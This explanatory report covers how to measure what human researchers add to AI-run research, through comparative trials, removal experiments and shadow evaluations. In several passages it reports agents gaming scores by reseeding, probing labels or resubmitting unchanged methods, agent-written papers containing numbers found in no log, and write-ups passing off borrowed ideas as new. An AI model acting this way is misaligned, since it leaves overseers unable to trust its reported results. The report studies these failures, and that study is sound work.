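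The result is also old. The events took place between February and November 2024, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the journal article appeared on 28 May 2026. The 37% success rate is therefore a poor guide to current agents, which can open files, run code and fix errors by themselves. OpenAI updated ChatGPT several times during the trial, but this did not bias the comparison, because each event had its own control group. The gap between human-only and AI-led teams was over 50 points at most events and slightly narrower at the last. The loss in error detection may persist with newer models if it came from people checking less carefully when they had an assistant, but the trial did not test that explanation.

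### Agents and people on the same research problems

Comparisons in AI research usually leave out mixed teams. RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, gave AI agents and human experts the same seven machine learning research tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with a total of 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the best agent. Those agents are long out of date, but the reversal shows that a comparison at a single time budget can be misleading.

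Anthropic has since published two comparisons using what it calls automated alignment researchers, agents that look for ways to make AI models behave as intended. In the first, Wen and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on training a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method closed, from 0 if the strong model did no better than its teacher to 1 if it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

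The agents had several advantages over the people. They worked 800 hours in total, while the two people worked 112, in eight-hour days. The agents could invent new methods, while the people tuned old ones, and they started with the people's implementations. They could also submit as many answers for scoring as they wanted. Some used this to try many random seeds and keep the best-scoring one, or to work out the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) states that the team detected and disqualified such entries. When the researchers applied the best method to mathematics and coding, it still scored 0.94 and 0.47 respectively, but it produced no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems.

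People also gave these agents more help than the phrase "automated researcher" suggests. They chose the problem, the data and how to score the results, and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and scored a little under 0.69, almost triple the human baseline. A few sentences of human guidance therefore raised the score by roughly 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each condition was tested with only one team of nine agents, so part of that difference may be luck. More guidance was not better, since agents that had to follow a fixed workflow did worse than agents that planned their own work.

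The second comparison, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), tested human guidance on a larger scale. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and flattery. Five agents at a time worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. For seven of the problems, the team also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test it and try again.

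The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for that long, at about $4 an hour each, costs roughly $130 for the models, plus GPUs. A researcher paid $150 an hour for eight hours costs $1,200. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison of ability, because the agents saw the result of each experiment before designing the next and the people did not.

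The size of the agents' lead depends heavily on which figures one compares. Anthropic reported that the agents' best methods from several runs closed an average of 85% of the gap to perfect behaviour on deception, while the six human ideas averaged 20%. The agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best human idea, which implies that the human idea closed roughly 70% of the gap.

Picking the best of many attempts also inflates a score. Suppose every method is equally good and random error in the scoring has a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of six human ideas will then appear about 4 points better than it is, and the best of 150 agent methods about 8 points better, so the agents would seem to lead by about 4 points when there is no difference. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and some of their agents tried to exploit it by resubmitting an unchanged method,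 hoping for a higher score. Scoring each side's winner again on fresh data would remove most of the bias.

The most useful part of the study for assessing the human contribution is a further experiment with 60 runs. In 30 of them, the agents began with one of the researchers' ideas, which they had to implement first but could later abandon. In the other 30, they chose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either.

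This seems to contradict the earlier study, where human directions made a large difference. However, the newer agents ran on a better model, and they began by surveying the research literature, almost all of it human work. That survey could have given them the starting points that people had supplied before. On flattery, 98% of the agents' methods followed a single published technique. The experiment therefore suggests that one more idea from a researcher added little to this kind of project. It does not estimate what would happen without the people who wrote the papers, chose the benchmarks and built the system the agents worked in.

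### Why adding people can lower the score

The two reviews by Vaccaro and colleagues show the same pattern, although they cover almost entirely different experiments. The differences are in standard deviations:

| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Mixed compared with the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the average of −0.23 in the 2024 review combines the loss of about half a standard deviation when the AI alone was better with a gain of 0.46 when the human alone was better. Teams showed losses on decisions and gains on creating content. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the studies from 2022–23 showed no overall effect.

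The newer figure of −0.35 comes from only 54 experiments, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers for that review. A second AI system found no wrong figures in a sample of 30 papers, but no independent person has checked the work on a large scale. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) examined 53 experiments in this field and found mostly one person working with one AI on games, object classification, or aviation and military tasks. This is a more serious problem for anyone studying research teams.

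Still, simple arithmetic explains why the pattern could appear in research as well. Suppose an AI makes a series of yes-or-no decisions and gets a share p of them right. A person reviews each one, corrects a share c of the AI's mistakes, and wrongly overturns a share s of its correct answers. The accuracy of the two together is

p + c(1 − p) − sp.

If the AI is right with probability p, and a person corrects a share c of its mistakes but spoils a share s of its correct answers, the person helps only if c(1 − p) is greater than sp, or equivalently if c/s is greater than p/(1 − p). Take a reviewer who corrects 30% of mistakes and spoils 5% of correct answers. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the reviewer raises accuracy from 80% to 82%. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the same reviewer lowers accuracy from 95% to about 92%, because there are fewer mistakes to correct and more correct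 answers to spoil. A reviewer whose skill stays the same therefore starts to lower accuracy once the AI is right more than about 86% of the time.

Real reviewers may well become worse because they adapt to the AI. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists losing vigilance after repeated exposure to accurate output as one of the ways people fail. This loss would lower c just as the AI's remaining mistakes become harder to spot. In one experiment cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when what they believed was an AI gave them wrong readings. In another, recruiters with a better AI read applications less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters with a deliberately flawed one.

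A three-arm trial can measure c and s if the laboratory saves the AI's answer before the person changes it and has graders score both versions. Comparing the scores would show whether a mixed team did badly because its members missed mistakes or because they overruled good work. Reviewers who miss mistakes need more time or better tools, but if they overrule good work, the laboratory could require them to rerun an experiment before rejecting its result. That requirement should reduce s far more than c.

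Research teams can also underperform for a reason this formula leaves out. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams had to produce an empirical paper using several AI tools. The tools generated material faster than the teams could evaluate it together, and because members worked in private chats, they had trouble keeping a shared understanding of the project. An agent working alone avoids these coordination problems, but it also lacks a team to evaluate its output.

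Dividing the work may help. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results, relative both to people alone and to the better partner alone, in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task. They did not assign the division of labour at random, so the experiments that used it may have differed in other ways. But the result fits the formula, since a person who handles a separate part of the task has fewer chances to overturn the AI's correct answers.

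Chess has already moved from a stage where people could improve a computer's play to one where they can only make it worse. In 1998, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers the match ended 3–3. The computers had removed much of the advantage of being the better player. People could still add something to the programs in 2005, when two amateurs with three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov attributed their win to skill in directing the programs, which had become more valuable than skill at chess.

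Stronger programs later made that skill worthless too, and chess reached the stage Cotra calls supremacy. Research may take longer to get there, because chess players never have to decide which game is worth playing or whether the scoring is right. A laboratory that wants to follow the trend should repeat its trial with each major new model. Chan and colleagues warn that such results are hard to compare over time, since each trial recruits different people. Keeping one old model as an additional AI-only arm would help. If its score changes between trials, the tasks or the grading must have changed, and the laboratory can allow for that before drawing conclusions about its researchers.

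## Taking people out of a research pipeline

A company with a working research pipeline can take people out of it and measure how much worse the results become, instead of assembling new teams for a three-arm trial. This is a human-removal ablation, an idea that comes from AI engineering.

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, introduced the term "ablation" to the field in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. In biology, it means removing part of an organism. Engineers know how they built each component of a speech recogniser, but not how much it adds to overall performance, so Newell proposed removing components and running the system again. This works only if the system degrades gracefully, meaning that it still runs, though less well, when a part is missing.

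In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran an ordinary ablation on a system of AI agents that takes a research topic through 23 stages to a finished paper. They gave it ten machine learning topics and kept the best of three attempts at each. The complete system finished all ten papers, with an average quality of 5.62 out of 10. Without the step in which agents argue over hypotheses and results, it still finished all ten, but average quality fell to 4.25. Without the component that repairs failed experiments, it finished only six.

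When Liu and colleagues removed the component that checks a paper's numbers against the experiment logs, the number of acceptable papers rose from three to five. But when they inspected the five papers, they found that three contained values that appeared in no log. A company that removes its human reviewers could see the same false improvement, because nobody would reject bad results. The people who grade the outcome therefore have to come from outside the pipeline.

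Removing people is harder than removing software because the people who remain adapt. A reviewer who sees worse projects coming in may spend longer on each, whereas a program runs the same way whether or not another program is missing. As in any AI-only arm, the agents must also be free to take over the missing people's work. The five main ways to run such an experiment remove different amounts of human work, so they answer different questions.

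### Removing people from the start

The most complete design removes people from whole projects. The company lists its upcoming projects, writes a task statement for each, and randomly assigns each one to its usual mixed teams or to agents alone. Nobody intervenes in an AI-only project between the task statement and the final result, and outside graders score both groups. The difference in average score is the loss from removing everyone after the task has been set.

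Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested a similar design in a large experiment on social science research. Their agents produced studies from four datasets. In 100 runs, people had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the decision to publish. In another 100, the system moved from stage to stage without approval. Expert reviewers found a critical failure in 16% of the runs with people and 72% of the runs without them. The gap was widest on a population register from Qing-dynasty China, where the rates were 16% with people and 88% without them. This register is probably rare in language models' training data.

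The two versions also differed in their code. In the version with people, fixed programs prepared the data and ran the statistics, while in the other a language model wrote the code for those steps. In a further 80 runs, the fixed programs and the human approvals each appeared to reduce failures, so people accounted for only part of the gap of 56 percentage points.

The failure rate also leaves out the research lost when projects are stopped. In the version with people, 35% of runs fell short of the reviewers' standard for establishing cause and effect, but only 16% counted as failures. At least 19 of the 100 runs therefore missed the standard without counting as failures, probably because a person had refused to approve them. Stopping a bad study prevents a false claim but doesn't produce a good one, so a company that wants to know how much research it would lose should score a stopped project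 as having no result.

Some researchers have taken themselves out of the pipeline without setting up a comparison group. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave coding agents a field or topic, access to the literature, and no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, faster than the two researchers could review them. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they estimate that checking everything would take months. Their work doesn't show how much people would have added, because no mixed team worked on the same topics and nobody has reviewed all of the output.

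None of these experiments took people out of a frontier AI developer's whole pipeline, and it is not clear that anyone has published one that did. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics, but none of them involves such an experiment. Their closest proposal, the three-arm trial on benchmark tasks, puts none of a company's own projects at risk.

### Splitting a live project

A company can avoid most of that risk by copying a project. At a checkpoint chosen in advance, it freezes the code, data, experiment logs, agents' notes and remaining budget. The usual team continues with one copy, and agents continue alone with the other. The two branches have no contact until outside graders have scored both results. Because agents' results vary between runs, the company should run the AI-only branch several times.

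*PaperClaw* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a research system that keeps its ideas, hypotheses and results in files from which a run can resume after any stage, so a team could split a project by copying those files. A researcher's memory is harder to copy. If the team knows that one dataset is unreliable but never wrote it down, the AI-only branch will be hampered by poor notes as well as by the absence of people. The team should spend a day writing down what it knows before the split, unless the company wants to know what would happen if its researchers left without notice.

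A split measures only what people add after the checkpoint, since both branches keep all the earlier human work. Splitting at several checkpoints can show when that earlier work matters. Suppose the team's own project ends with a score of 100. Agents reach 60 if they take over after one month, 88 after two months, and 97 after three. The second month of human work then added 28 points to what the agents could achieve, and the third added 9. All three comparisons use the same human branch, so each additional split requires only more computing.

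The company should choose the checkpoints by date or at random. If the researchers choose, they will probably wait until the project is going smoothly, which is when the agents need them least.

### Removing people from one stage at a time

A company that can't take people out of whole projects may take them out of a single stage. For example, agents could choose the ideas in one group of projects and review the results in another, with people doing everything else as usual. This shows the effect of automating one stage while the others stay the same. However, adding up these effects can give a very poor estimate of what would happen if every stage were automated.

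Take a pipeline in which people choose the ideas and review the results:

| People choose ideas | People review results | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 100 |
| No | Yes | 90 |
| Yes | No | 92 |
| No | No | 50 |

Removing people from idea selection lowers the score from 100 to 90, and removing them from review lowers it to 92. Removing them from both lowers it to 50, well below the 82 expected from adding the two losses. The combined loss is larger because people at either stage can partly compensate for the absence of people at the other. When agents choose the ideas, human reviewers catch most of the bad projects before they do harm. When agents review the results, few bad projects reach them because people have already rejected the worst ideas.

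The company can detect this by also starting from the AI-only pipeline and adding people back one stage at a time. In the example, adding people to idea selection alone raises the score from 50 to 92, and adding them to review alone raises it from 50 to 90. Each group therefore adds about 40 points when the other is absent and about 10 when the other is present. Testing every combination of people and agents across six stages would take 64 versions of the pipeline. Changing one stage at a time takes 14: the full pipeline, the AI-only pipeline, six versions that each remove people from one stage of the full pipeline, and six that each add people to one stage of the AI-only pipeline.

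The stages can also depend on each other in the opposite way. Liu and colleagues gave their system expert advice at different points, again on ten topics but with one run per topic. The advice came from scripts and not from live people. They averaged quality over finished papers only. Counting an unfinished paper as 0 gives the last column:

| Advice | Stages covered | Papers finished | Average quality, finished papers | Average quality, all topics |
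|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8 of 10 | 4.03 | 3.2 |
| Before the experiments | 3 | 8 of 10 | 4.28 | 3.4 |
| After the experiments | 3 | 6 of 10 | 5.08 | 3.0 |
| Before and after | 6 | 8 of 10 | 7.27 | 5.8 |
| At every stage | 23 | 10 of 10 | 5.19 | 5.2 |

Across all topics, removing only the early advice lowers the average score from 5.8 to 3.0, and removing only the late advice lowers it to 3.4. Removing both lowers it to 3.2, about the same as removing either one. The two separate losses add up to 5.2 points, twice the 2.6 points lost when both kinds of advice are removed. Early advice on the design helped little if the finished paper claimed too much, and late advice on the writing could not supply evidence that the experiments had failed to produce.

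The experiment ran each of ten topics only once, so a repeat could easily give different figures. Scripts also can't compensate as live reviewers can, which may be why this experiment shows none of the pattern in the invented example. The sum of single-stage losses can therefore be smaller or larger than the loss from removing people from those stages together, and only an experiment that does so can show which.

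In one of the ten topics, the task was to compare methods for choosing a model when data are scarce. Without advice, the system tested eight methods, got exactly zero for all of them, and wrote a paper anyway. Its automatic check accepted the paper because the zeros were real measurements. The scripted advice was to make sure that the methods produced different results, and with it the paper's score rose from 4 to 8. A person who asked whether the results differed would have produced almost all of that improvement in very little time.

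### Rationing human hours

To find out how much human time a pipeline needs, a company can limit it. It assigns projects by lot to 100%, 50%, 10% or 0% of the usual human hours, lets people decide how to spend the hours they get, and plots the average score against the limit. For projects that normally take 40 hours of human work, the results might be:

| Human hours | Share of usual | Average score |
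|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 100 |
| 20 | 50% | 97 |
| 4 | 10% | 88 |
| 0 | 0% | 60 |

The first four human hours add 28 points, or 7 per hour, while the last 20 add 3, or 0.15 per hour. A company that tested only the 50% limit and extrapolated in a straight line to zero hours would expect 94 points without people. The curve is steep near zero because people with few hours spend them on the decisions that matter most. Testing any claim about removing everyone therefore requires projects with no human hours.

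The company has to enforce the limits by recording the researchers' time, including time spent reading output and answering an agent's questions in chat. Otherwise the researchers may save a struggling project by working in the evenings, and the 10% projects will look better than they should.

Liu and colleagues' results show why people should be free to choose where they spend their time. Advice at six selected stages produced better finished papers than advice at all 23, and they conclude that targeted help beats constant oversight. But the two setups differed in more than the amount of help. At most of the 23 stages the script only approved the work, and the six-stage setup also allowed extra pauses when the system was uncertain. The six-stage setup's lead of 2.1 points shrinks to 0.6 when unfinished papers count as 0. The results support putting help where it matters, but there are too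 few of them to show that more help makes research worse.

### Replacing one person's decisions

The narrowest design replaces one decision and leaves the rest of the pipeline unchanged. Whenever a researcher chooses the next experiment, the company records the options, asks a model to choose from the same list, and draws another option at random. The same agent then carries out all three choices with the same computing power. If the researcher's choices lead to an average score of 70, the model's to 68 and the random ones to 50, the researcher's judgment adds 20 points over chance but only 2 over the model. Without the random choices, a tie between the researcher and the model could mean either that both have good judgment or that the decision didn't matter. In some runs, the model should also propose its own options, since part of a researcher's skill is thinking of them.

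The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* describes a test in which Anthropic used real research sessions to compare an AI's proposed next step with the researcher's. Judges preferred the AI's step in 50% of cases for Claude Opus 4.7 and 60% for Claude Mythos. This is weaker evidence than the results of carrying out both steps would be, because a proposal can look better but work worse.

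TasteVal, the test by Jaffe and Sherburn, replaces a whole series of decisions and scores the results. On each of the eight tasks, a person or a model chooses the experiments and interprets the reports. Jaffe and Sherburn did not tell the coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, whether it was working for a person or a model. AI monitors checked the messages in both directions to keep the coding agent from making the research decisions itself.

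Twenty-four experts attempted the tasks, with at least two on each, after being paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading the relevant literature. The human figure is the best expert attempt on each task, which is a high standard for the model to meet because its own figure is an average of up to six runs per task.

Efficiency here depends on how much computing each side needed to reach the lower of the two final scores. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 times the efficiency of the best expert attempts, so it would typically match a 40-hour human result in about 17 hours. The 95% confidence interval is wide (1.15 to 4.37), mainly because the result varies so much by task. Opus 5.5 refused to work on one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task for everyone barely changes the result.

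TasteVal measures skill at choosing experiments and interpreting results separately from skill at coding. This could have put models at a disadvantage, since they normally see their own code. Jaffe and Sherburn checked by letting Opus 4.8 do both jobs, and its efficiency relative to the experts was 0.80, close to the 0.84 it scored when the jobs were separated. For problems like these eight, a company could probably let the best model choose the experiments instead of an expert working without AI and lose nothing.

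Most research problems are less clearly defined than TasteVal's tasks, which all have a score that usually takes under ten minutes to compute and experiments that fit on a single GPU. In versions of four tasks that hid the scoring rule, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 of the expert standard. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts could also see the rule when they did the tasks, and they would probably have been slower without it. So models may depend on a clear score, but the drop doesn't show that people depend on it less.

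TasteVal also leaves out the choice of problem. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, tested that choice in political science. They asked 19 models for research proposals and had PhD candidates and AI graders compare them with condensed versions of papers by Jim Snyder, a leading scholar in the field. The graders usually preferred the study designs of models released in 2026 to the papers' designs, but they mostly found the models' questions less valuable. The finding about questions may depend on who does the grading, because the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were good.

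Anthropic built TASTE, its test of judgment on safety research proposals, only from cases where human researchers agreed. This makes the scores more reliable but excludes disputed proposals, and a researcher with unusual judgment may contribute most by backing one of those. To measure that contribution, a company would have to fund some of the proposals that people and models disagree about and wait for the results.

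### How many projects a trial needs

Suppose projects score out of 100 with a standard deviation of 20 points, and removing people really loses 10 points. The number of projects that each arm needs is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 10² ≈ 63.

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where there is none to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the loss (80% power). Few companies have 126 comparable projects to spare, but a trial with ten projects in each arm has only about a one in five chance of detecting the same loss. Even if the two averages were equal, the 95% confidence interval for their difference would run from about −19 to +19 points.

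A small trial that finds no difference does not show that people add nothing. In an extreme example, Ye and colleagues had an AI judge grade one paper that their system wrote alone and one that it wrote with human guidance, on a different topic. Both scored 7.0. With only one paper of each kind, a tie would be unsurprising even if guidance raised scores by two points.

A company that wants to show that people add little needs an equivalence test. With a margin of 5 points in either direction, and if there is really no difference, the test needs

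n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² × 20² / 5² ≈ 275

projects per arm. A company that cares only about a loss, and not about a possible gain from removing people, can use a one-sided test with about 198. These figures assume that people add exactly nothing. If they add 2 points, showing that the loss is under 5 takes about 550 projects per arm, because the true value is closer to the margin.

Splitting live projects reduces these numbers, because two branches of the same project tend to do well or badly together. If their scores have a correlation of 0.7, the variance of the difference between them is 2 × 20² × (1 − 0.7) = 240, compared with 800 for unrelated projects. The requirements fall by the same proportion:

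| Aim | Separate projects, per arm | Split projects, pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a loss of 10 points | 63 | 19 |
| Show that the difference is under 5 points either way | 275 | 83 |
| Show only that the loss is under 5 points | 198 | 60 |

Splitting at a later checkpoint should raise the correlation between the branches, since they share more of their history. But it also leaves less human work to remove, so the loss will usually be smaller and harder to detect. Splitting early and using more pairs is better for measuring the whole human contribution.

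Adding projects reduces the standard error more than repeating runs of the same projects. Suppose half of that variance of 240 comes from luck in individual runs and half from real differences in how much people add to each project. Ten projects with six runs of each branch give a standard error of 3.7 points. Sixty projects with one run of each branch take the same number of runs and give a standard error of 2.0 points. TasteVal has the same limitation, because six runs per task can't make up for having only eight tasks.

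### Failures particular to removal

The most likely failure is that a researcher steps in to help the AI-only branch, because researchers find it hard to watch an agent waste a week on a bug they could fix in five minutes. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) includes a complete record of the human interventions in an agent-run research programme. When progress stalled, the people in charge changed the agent's instructions to favour structural changes over tuning and made it read its full research log at the start of each session. They did not prescribe a new research direction, but noticing that a line of work has stopped producing results is a large part of a supervisor's job. Because they recorded every intervention, readers can judge how autonomous the programme was.

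Rescuing a few stalled AI-only projects can hide most of the human contribution. Suppose mixed teams average 70 and 20 AI-only projects would average 55, including four that stall at a score of 10. If staff rescue those four and each ends at 70, the AI-only average rises to 67, and the apparent contribution of people falls from 15 points to 3. The company should therefore use each rescued project's score from when the rescue began. Excluding the four projects would also understate the contribution, since the other 16 average 66. Staff must still be able to stop an agent that is doing something dangerous, and a project they stop should also keep its score from that moment.

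Managers may also keep their most important projects out of the trial. If people add 50 points to the most important fifth of projects and 5 points to the rest, they add 14 points on average, but a trial without that fifth would give a figure of 5. Managers have good reason to protect those projects, but the company can remove most of the risk by having agents work on a copy that nobody depends on, while the team carries on as usual and the company uses the team's result. If some projects still have to stay out, the company should report how many and why.

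Results can leak between branches through shared code, chat channels or the agents' memory. Liu and colleagues' system, for example, stores lessons from each run, including human feedback, and adds them to the instructions for later runs. If an AI-only project used the same store as a mixed one, it would inadvertently receive human advice. Each branch therefore needs its own copy of the store, frozen at the split, and no access to the other branch's files. The people in the mixed branch shouldn't see the AI-only results either, since they could copy a good idea and make the mixed team look better than it is.

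Short trials favour whichever side makes its progress early. In TasteVal, only 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their result in the last 10 of their 40 hours of computing, compared with 43% of runs by the newer Claude Fable 5.1. A trial that ended at 30 hours would have missed those late gains. If people keep finding improvements after agents have run out of ideas, a trial that ends too soon will also miss part of what people add. Some losses appear only after a project is over, such as when another team builds on the result and finds a data error that a reviewer would have caught. The company should let the trial run for as long as its projects normally take, and have the results graded again some months later, after other teams have tried to use them.

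## Giving AI a question that human researchers have already answered

Three-arm trials need paid experts, and removal experiments need a company willing to experiment on its own projects. A cheaper approach is to reuse existing human research, which an outsider can do without a company's cooperation. The evaluator takes a question that people have answered, gives it to an AI system that can't have seen the answer, lets the system work alone, and compares the two results. The human work may have taken months, whereas RE-Bench and TasteVal had to keep their tasks short because they recruited people to attempt each one. However, the evaluator controls only the AI's half of the comparison.

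### Setting up the comparison

The evaluator first needs a question whose answer is not in the model's training data. A finished but unpublished paper is the safest source. A recently published paper also works if the model's training data end before the paper came out and the agent has no internet access. *ResearchGym* (2026) builds tasks from recent publications by withholding the method that each paper introduced, and an agent running on GPT-5 beat the existing baselines in only 1 of 15 runs. The source paper's authors can write the task statement, but they may give away part of the answer without noticing, so an outside specialist should try to guess the method from the statement alone.

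The evaluator should ask the researchers who answered the question how much computing it needs, and give the agent at least that much. Matching the months they spent makes little sense, because an agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon. The evaluator should also record how much of its budget the agent leaves unspent. If the agent stops with half its budget left, a larger budget probably wouldn't have helped, but if it runs out halfway through the work, it might have done better with more.

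If the result is a number, such as the accuracy of a trained model, the evaluator can run the human method and the AI's method several times each on the same machines. If the result is a paper, somebody has to judge it. The original authors know the question best, but they also know which work is the AI's and may prefer their own approach. Anonymous conference review avoids that bias but is very inconsistent. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the papers accepted by one were rejected by the other. Independent specialists who grade both papers without knowing which one is the AI's would be better than either, if the evaluator can afford them.

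The evaluator checks for leaks before and after the run. Before it, the evaluator compares the model's training cutoff with the date of the paper's first preprint, talk or code release, and prompts the model, with no tools available, to describe the paper's method. Afterwards, the evaluator searches the agent's transcripts for the method's name and for details that only someone who knew the paper would use. Each new model needs a fresh check because its training data will usually be more recent.

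### Two unpublished papers and six days

Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues introduced a strict version of this design, which they call a shadow evaluation, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). The human paper is unpublished, and its authors grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The study took one research question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS. The "Personas" question was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The "TabPFN" question, named after a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data, was how to detect, before the correct answers are known, that such a model has become less accurate on new data.

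Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program that works with models from different companies. It had six days, $3,000 for model use, GPU credits, its own virtual machine and access to the web. It could send drafts to a reviewing agent and to three outside AI review tools. The staff fixed a software bug, extended the original five-day deadline by a day, and asked for a more readable rewrite, but gave no advice specific to either question.

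The original authors rejected both papers:

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The agents handled the engineering, although nine of eleven collaborators on the study had predicted, before seeing any results, that they would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and repaired four rented GPU machines that kept crashing because of a missing directory. Their first ideas were also good, and both reviewers noticed that these ideas resembled their own early approaches.

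The agents went wrong when their first experiments failed. The TabPFN agent tested six approaches on data with artificial changes and rejected all six within fourteen hours. It spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it had been looking for could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

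An AI reviewer had already made Nguyen's objection that failing with six hand-designed statistics does not establish that nothing works. The agents' internal reviews never recommended acceptance, but the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside tools. The agents did not need a person to find the flaws, but a person might still have helped by saying which flaw was fatal and insisting on a fresh start.

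The two rejections don't measure the gap between the agents and the human researchers, because nobody graded the human papers on the same scale. Good human papers get rejected too, so the reviewers' detailed criticisms are stronger evidence than their verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that the reviewers were co-authors of the study and that its core team is known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They released the reviews and much of the other material so that others could check their interpretation. Two papers are also a very small sample, since agents that succeeded on 78% of such questions would still fail on both about 5% of the time.

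### Would a better agent setup have done more?

Before the runs, two thirds of the surveyed collaborators said that a failure might be due to limitations of the agent setup. A reader made a similar point in a comment on *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study from AI as Normal Technology. Tracking a budget, deciding when to stop exploring and calling in a reviewer may depend as much on the software around the model as on the model itself. The study therefore tested Opus 4.8 and OpenClaw together.

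Kirgis and colleagues reran the TabPFN question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in Codex, OpenAI's program for running agents. Whenever the agent stopped early with money and time left, a second copy of the model reviewed its draft and the work resumed. The new agent found a real dataset to test its ideas on, a clear improvement, but its experiments were still too small and its paper contributed nothing new. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving almost 100 hours unused and only a few hundred dollars for writing.

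This makes it less likely that OpenClaw alone caused the failure, but it was one run on one question, and the researchers had spent less effort on the Codex setup. Settings clearly matter, since pilot runs of Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning produced papers so poor that the researchers didn't send them to the authors. But when the researchers asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the setup, it made sweeping changes based on a single example and fixed none of the main problems.

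Whether the setup matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A company deciding whether it can do without its researchers should test the best combination of model and software it has, since that is what would replace them. A forecaster needs to know whether the weakness is in the model or the software, since a company could rewrite the software in a few weeks. The models in this study are also no longer the best available, so the grades apply to the agents of mid-2026, not those of December.

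### Matching a known training method

InnovationEval, Owen and Bye's test of whether AI can invent a training method, uses a numerical score instead of reviewers' judgment. Agents had to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique human researchers developed in early 2026 that improves a language model after its initial training by having it learn from its own earlier mistakes. An agent's score is its technique's improvement over a strong existing method, as a share of SDPO's improvement over the same method. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

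| Model | Knew SDPO from training? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 15% of SDPO's gain |
| Claude Fable 5 | No | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Very probably | Highest score, still below SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Very probably | Tried SDPO but abandoned it, still below SDPO |

GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the gain on a generous count, but it made training much slower. It achieved 15% when the methods were compared after similar training time, and even that gain seems to have come from earlier methods the model had access to. Fable 5's 2% amounts to no improvement. Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which is why Kirgis and colleagues did not use it for their main runs. If Owen and Bye tested a version with the same limits, its result partly reflects Anthropic's policy.

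Both models acknowledged that their reruns would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 even described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups also presented borrowed ideas as new and described in detail mechanisms that had very little effect. Grading the write-ups instead of rerunning the methods would have made the agents seem much closer to the human result. The agents in the shadow evaluations, by contrast, dropped their more marketable claims in favour of negative results. This may be because luck can raise a benchmark score but does little to satisfy a reviewer who examines the whole argument.

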